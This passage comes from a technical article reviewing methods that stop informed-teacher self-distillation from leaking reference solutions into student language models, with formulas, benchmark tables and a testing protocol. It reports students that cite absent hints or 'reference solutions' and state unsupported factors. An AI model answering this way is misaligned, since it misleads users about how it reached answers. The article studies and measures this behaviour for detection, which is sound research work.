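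This is some of the most direct evidence that the amount of hidden information in the teacher's text matters, because only the prompt changed. Success also rose without a larger teacher, reaching 82.1% after one round and 91.8% after two when the student's own model served as the informed teacher. In a shopping task, the method raised the student's score from 29.4 to 61.8. But these tasks reward good search habits, and a teacher can describe patterns in a household game, such as phones being on desks, in general terms. The factors of a particular equation can't be generalized this way, and Peng and colleagues found that telling a writer to hide an answer could increase the answer's influence.

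Another approach trains the teacher along with the student. π-Distill, from February 2026, is designed for cases where a developer can see a stronger model's actions but not its reasoning. A single model serves as both teacher and student, learning at the same time to complete the task with those actions in its prompt and without them. On several agent benchmarks, this outperformed the usual supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, even though the usual method had access to the stronger model's full reasoning. Joint training may help because the teacher, unlike a frozen one, can adapt to what the student is able to follow.

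A developer can also show the teacher less of the solution. Robert and Qader report that one method, ATESD, adjusts how much the teacher sees according to how fast the student is improving. It raised scores by 0.95 to 2.33 points on three Qwen3 models. In the same work, showing the whole solution was not reliably the best choice.

### Letting the checker decide the direction

An informed teacher can lower the probability of a correct answer because the answer differs from its own wording. *More Informed Teachers, Less Reliable Supervision* (2026) examines this in question answering with retrieved documents. In one analysis, 57.6% of the selected correct answer passages received a negative weight overall. In all three complete runs on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, students did better when the teacher was given only the answer than when it was also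 given the supporting evidence.

RLSD, the repair that Yang and colleagues proposed after finding leakage, takes this decision away from the teacher. A checker marks each rollout right or wrong, and GRPO turns the marks into advantages as usual. The sign of the advantage A decides whether training raises or lowers the rollout's tokens. The teacher, which sees the final answer, only affects by how much. For each token, the method computes

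w = P_T / P_S if A is positive, or P_S / P_T if A is negative,

and then

token's advantage = A × [1 − λ + λ × clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)],

where "clip" moves any value outside the range to its nearest end. Yang and colleagues set ε to 0.2 and start λ at 0.5.

In the earlier quadratic example, the student gave "1" and "2" a probability of 0.5 each, and the teacher gave them 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose a correct rollout has an advantage of +1.7. For "2", w is 1.8, which the clip reduces to 1.2, and the token's advantage becomes 1.7 × 1.1, or 1.87. The advantage of "1" becomes 1.7 × 0.9, or 1.53. In a wrong rollout with an advantage of −0.6, "2" gets −0.54 and "1" gets −0.66. The teacher shifts credit and blame towards the tokens that deserve them, but it cannot change the sign of a token's advantage.

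On five tests with images, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct averaged 56.2% with RLSD and 53.9% with GRPO. RLSD also did better than GRPO trained for twice as many steps. Adding an ordinary distillation loss to GRPO gave only 52.9%, so combining the two signals is not enough by itself.

These settings give the teacher little influence. With λ at 0.5, it can change a token's advantage by at most 10%. Yang and colleagues then reduce λ to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps, after which the method is plain GRPO. Small early changes could matter if they affect what the student explores later, and the student's token probabilities did stay more spread out than under GRPO. Still, the 2.3-point gain needs to be replicated because the change to training is so small.

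Heakl and colleagues' rerun gave a weaker result. They trained for 50 steps, let the teacher change an advantage by up to 25%, and phased out the teacher's influence by step 25.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | RLSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 39.7% | 41.2% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 58.4% | 57.4% | 58.5% |

The 41.0% is the mean of the five test scores in the paper, although the paper lists the average for that row as 40.05%. Each average has a standard error of 0.8 or 0.9 points, so neither comparison with GRPO is conclusive. Training took only slightly longer with RLSD (6 hours 15 minutes) than with GRPO (5 hours 58 minutes).

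Their own variant, CEPO, replaces the student's probability in the ratio with that of a second teacher that sees a wrong answer. A word like "so" is about equally likely under both teachers, so its ratio is near 1, but a step that only the correct answer supports gets more credit. CEPO reached 43.4% and 60.6% on the two models. It also used a learning rate five times as high as the other methods, so the second teacher may not be the only reason for these scores.

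Yang and colleagues describe RLSD as structurally immune to leakage, but their guarantee covers only the direction of each update. If a correct rollout happened to cite a missing solution, training would still reinforce the citation, as GRPO would.

### Keeping part of the difference between two teachers

Other methods keep distillation but change the probabilities that the student has to match. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, uses two teachers. One sees the first half of the reference reasoning, without the final answer, and the other sees everything. The method, AR-OPD, starts from the partly informed teacher and moves some of the way towards the fully informed one:

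target(v) ∝ P_part(v) × [P_full(v) / P_part(v)]^λ.

With λ = 0 the student copies the partly informed teacher, and with λ = 1 it copies the fully informed one. If the partly informed teacher gives "2" a probability of 0.6 and the fully informed one gives it 0.9, the student's target probability for "2" is about 0.81 at the default λ of 0.6.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 65.2% on seven tests in mathematics, programming, chemistry and medicine when trained with the partly informed teacher, 67.9% with the fully informed one and 70.3% with AR-OPD. Including the second half of the solution helped, and using it at reduced strength helped more.

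The choice of λ may account for some of that lead. The scores of 74.6% on MATH-500 and 57.5% on the AMC match the best results in a sweep over λ, but those results came from different settings, 0.8 for MATH-500 and 0.6 for the AMC. At 0.6, the MATH-500 score was 71.6%, slightly below the 71.8% for full imitation. The AMC set has 40 problems, so the 2.5-point lead there amounts to one problem.

Zhang also counted shortcuts, including appeals to an invisible reference solution. Over 21 checkpoints, the average count was 7.5 with AR-OPD and 13.0 with full imitation. At the last checkpoint, the counts were 18 and 23, so AR-OPD slowed the problem but didn't prevent it. AR-OPD's accuracy lead was largest on long answers, reaching 7.2 points on answers of 768 to 1,024 tokens. However, problems were grouped by the length of each student's own answers, so the two students' groups may contain different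 problems. The second teacher requires another pass over every attempt.

### Subtracting what the solution predicts by itself

Shen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Purified OPSD*, try to separate useful advice from mere familiarity with the solution's text. They add a copy of the model that sees the solution but not the problem. If this copy already favours a token, they reason, the teacher's preference for it comes from the solution's wording and not from working on the problem. The student's target is

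target(v) ∝ P₀(v) × P_T(v) / P_R(v),

where P₀ is the untrained model with only the problem, P_T the usual informed teacher, and P_R the copy with only the solution.

In the quadratic example, the untrained model gives "2" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.9. If the copy with only the solution also gives it 0.9, the teacher and the copy cancel and the target stays at 0.5. If the copy gives it 0.7, the target rises to about 0.79.

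The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. Each pair of figures comes from two training datasets.

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary self-distillation | Purified OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 60.9%, 62.3% | 66.0%, 65.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 60.5%, 59.4% | 63.7%, 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.7% | 38.5%, 38.2% | 40.8%, 40.8% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.3% | 59.8%, 59.0% | 63.2%, 63.3% |

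Shen and colleagues report the best of four checkpoints on each test, which raises both trained students' scores relative to the untrained model's. This selection does not explain why one method improved scores and the other mostly lowered them. Qiu and Agarwal also found gains with the method that improved scores, though smaller ones, making it the best replicated of the fixes to the distillation target. It added less than 10% to training time.

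Purified OPSD also kept the students' expressions of doubt stable, with counts of words such as "wait" and "maybe" staying near 70,000 for both Qwen3-8B and the DeepSeek model. Under ordinary self-distillation, the count fell from 73,000 to 40,000 for Qwen3-8B. It rose from 71,000 to 115,000 for the DeepSeek model, because "wait" more than doubled while some other words declined. An informed teacher can therefore make a student express doubt either less or more often.

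Shen and colleagues' explanation is less certain than their results. They conclude that ordinary self-distillation drives the student to memorise the reference solution, because the change they attribute to the solution was larger than the teacher's whole update and the rest of the update partly cancelled it. But they measured that change by comparing a model that sees only the solution with a student that sees only the problem, so it also includes the effect of removing the problem. Restoring the problem would reverse that effect, so the same large change and partial cancellation could appear without any memorisation.

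### Following the teacher less where it disagrees

*DemoPSD* blends the teacher's probabilities with the student's at every token:

target(v) ∝ P_T(v)^(1 − α) × P_S(v)^α.

The student's share, α, rises with the disagreement between the two models, on the assumption that strong disagreement signals hidden information. The method caps α at 0.15. In the quadratic example, the models disagree enough to bring α close to the cap, but the target for "2" falls only from 0.90 to 0.87. The average α at the end of training was between 0.03 and 0.06.

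With Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the student, accuracy on four sets of science questions averaged 65.1%, compared with 63.4% for SDPO and 60.5% for GRPO. The lead over SDPO was larger on GPQA, graduate-level questions that the students had not trained for, where the student averaged 54.4% and SDPO's student averaged 46.5%. In chemistry, SDPO's student reached 71.7% on questions like those in its training, but its accuracy on GPQA fell from a peak of 40.5% to 28.6%.

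The setting that controls how quickly α rises was different for each subject. In biology, one value gave a score of 39.3% and another gave 36.9%, the same as SDPO. The proof that the method reduces leakage is also less informative than it sounds. It defines leakage as the squared difference between the log-probabilities of teacher and student, then shows that multiplying the difference by 1 − α reduces leakage. When α is at its cap, the reduction is 28%.

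A teacher and student may disagree because the teacher has seen the factors or because the student is making a mistake it could learn to avoid, so disagreement is an ambiguous signal. Robert and Qader describe a study that compared the teacher's push on each token with the push that would best help the student succeed. The two agreed on about half of the tokens, and distilling only on those would improve the signal by an estimated factor of ten to fifteen. But identifying those tokens requires knowing how the attempt turns out, and no method has yet turned that estimate into a gain.

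### Would the repairs work without the solution?

All of these methods assume that the solution adds both something useful and something harmful to the teacher's scores. The controls with missing or irrelevant solutions cast doubt on whether it adds anything useful. Radevski and colleagues add evidence from the updates, where correct and incorrect solutions pushed the student's tokens in nearly the same directions. The signals differed mainly near the end and on the final answer, which contribute little to the loss. A solution to an unrelated problem gave a clearly different signal. The teacher seems to respond much more to the topic and general course of the reasoning than to whether it is correct.

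If giving the teacher the solution contributes little, the simplest fix is to leave it out. This is realistic when the teacher has another advantage over the student, such as thinking mode or greater size. When the two are otherwise identical, the developer has to either fix the informed teacher or use plain reinforcement learning.

Even there, a gain from Purified OPSD need not come from the solution. Suppose the solution is left blank. The informed teacher is then the same as the untrained model, but the copy that is not given the problem still differs from it. The target becomes P₀(v) × P₀(v) / P_R(v), which favours tokens that the problem makes more likely. The student would learn to rely more on the problem, which could improve it without any solution.

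Each repair therefore needs its own version of the irrelevant-solution control. For Purified OPSD, a blank solution would be enough. For RLSD, the developer could give the teacher a random answer. If the student still beat GRPO, the gain would have come from uneven credit, not from the answer. For *DemoPSD*, a fixed α with the same average would show whether adjusting α by disagreement helps.

### Testing a student before release

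Suppose a developer has trained a model on quadratic equations with an informed teacher and wants to know whether it depends on the missing factors. The developer compares it with the model from before training and a model trained the same way without the hints. The developer tests all three on 1,000 new equations, using three prompts for each. For x² − 11x + 24 = 0, one prompt has no hint, one has the correct hint (x − 3)(x − 8), and one has the wrong hint (x − 4)(x − 6). The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

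| Prompt | Before training | Trained without hints | Trained with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 60% | 72% | 64% |
| Correct hint | 90% | 92% | 98% |
| Wrong hint | 50% | 62% | 21% |

The student scores modestly higher than the untrained model on the task it will face at deployment, but training with hints left it 8 points below the control. Testing with the correct hint hides this loss, because the student then scores highest of the three.

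The wrong hint tests whether the student checks what it reads. The student could reject the hint by multiplying out (x − 4)(x − 6), which gives a middle term of −10x. Some loss is normal. When Qiu and Agarwal showed untrained models a solution to another problem, the models recovered from errors 7 to 15 points less often than with no solution. Here the control loses 10 points and the student loses 43. The student's larger loss matters most for a product whose users paste in their own working.

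Whether the developer can trust such a table depends on sample size. With 1,000 equations and one answer to each, the 8-point gap has a margin of error of about 4 points, compared with about 24 for 30 equations. Robert and Qader also recommend several samples and training seeds, equal computing budgets, a model from outside the Qwen family, and problems published after the model's original training. Newer problems help because some models can complete half of the 2024 AIME questions from memory.

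Next, the developer searches the answers to the bare equations for references to absent material, such as "the hint", "the given factors" or "the reference solution". A second model checks a sample for factors that appear without a reason. These checks need many answers because the faults can be rare. Finding no faults in 1,000 answers only rules out rates above about 3 in 1,000. A sample of that size could easily miss the rise in unsupported claims that Wu and colleagues measured.

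The developer should next test the student on unfamiliar tasks, starting with ones close to the training data. The equation x² − 11x + 23 = 0 has no whole-number factors, so a student that has learned to state factors will state false ones. A sound student will try a few pairs and then use the quadratic formula. Finding the sides of a rectangle with perimeter 22 and area 24 gives the original equation, but the student has to set it up first. The developer should then test other subjects, since SDPO's student got worse at unfamiliar chemistry while doing well on the familiar kind.

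Long answers need a separate test with a generous length limit, because the losses that Kaur and colleagues found did not appear at short limits. The developer can group problems by how much the untrained model wrote before solving them, and compare accuracy within each group. Grouping by the trained student's answers would be misleading, because if the student has learned to stop early, its hardest problems would be grouped with the short ones. For each group, the developer should also record how often at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, to detect any loss of less common approaches.
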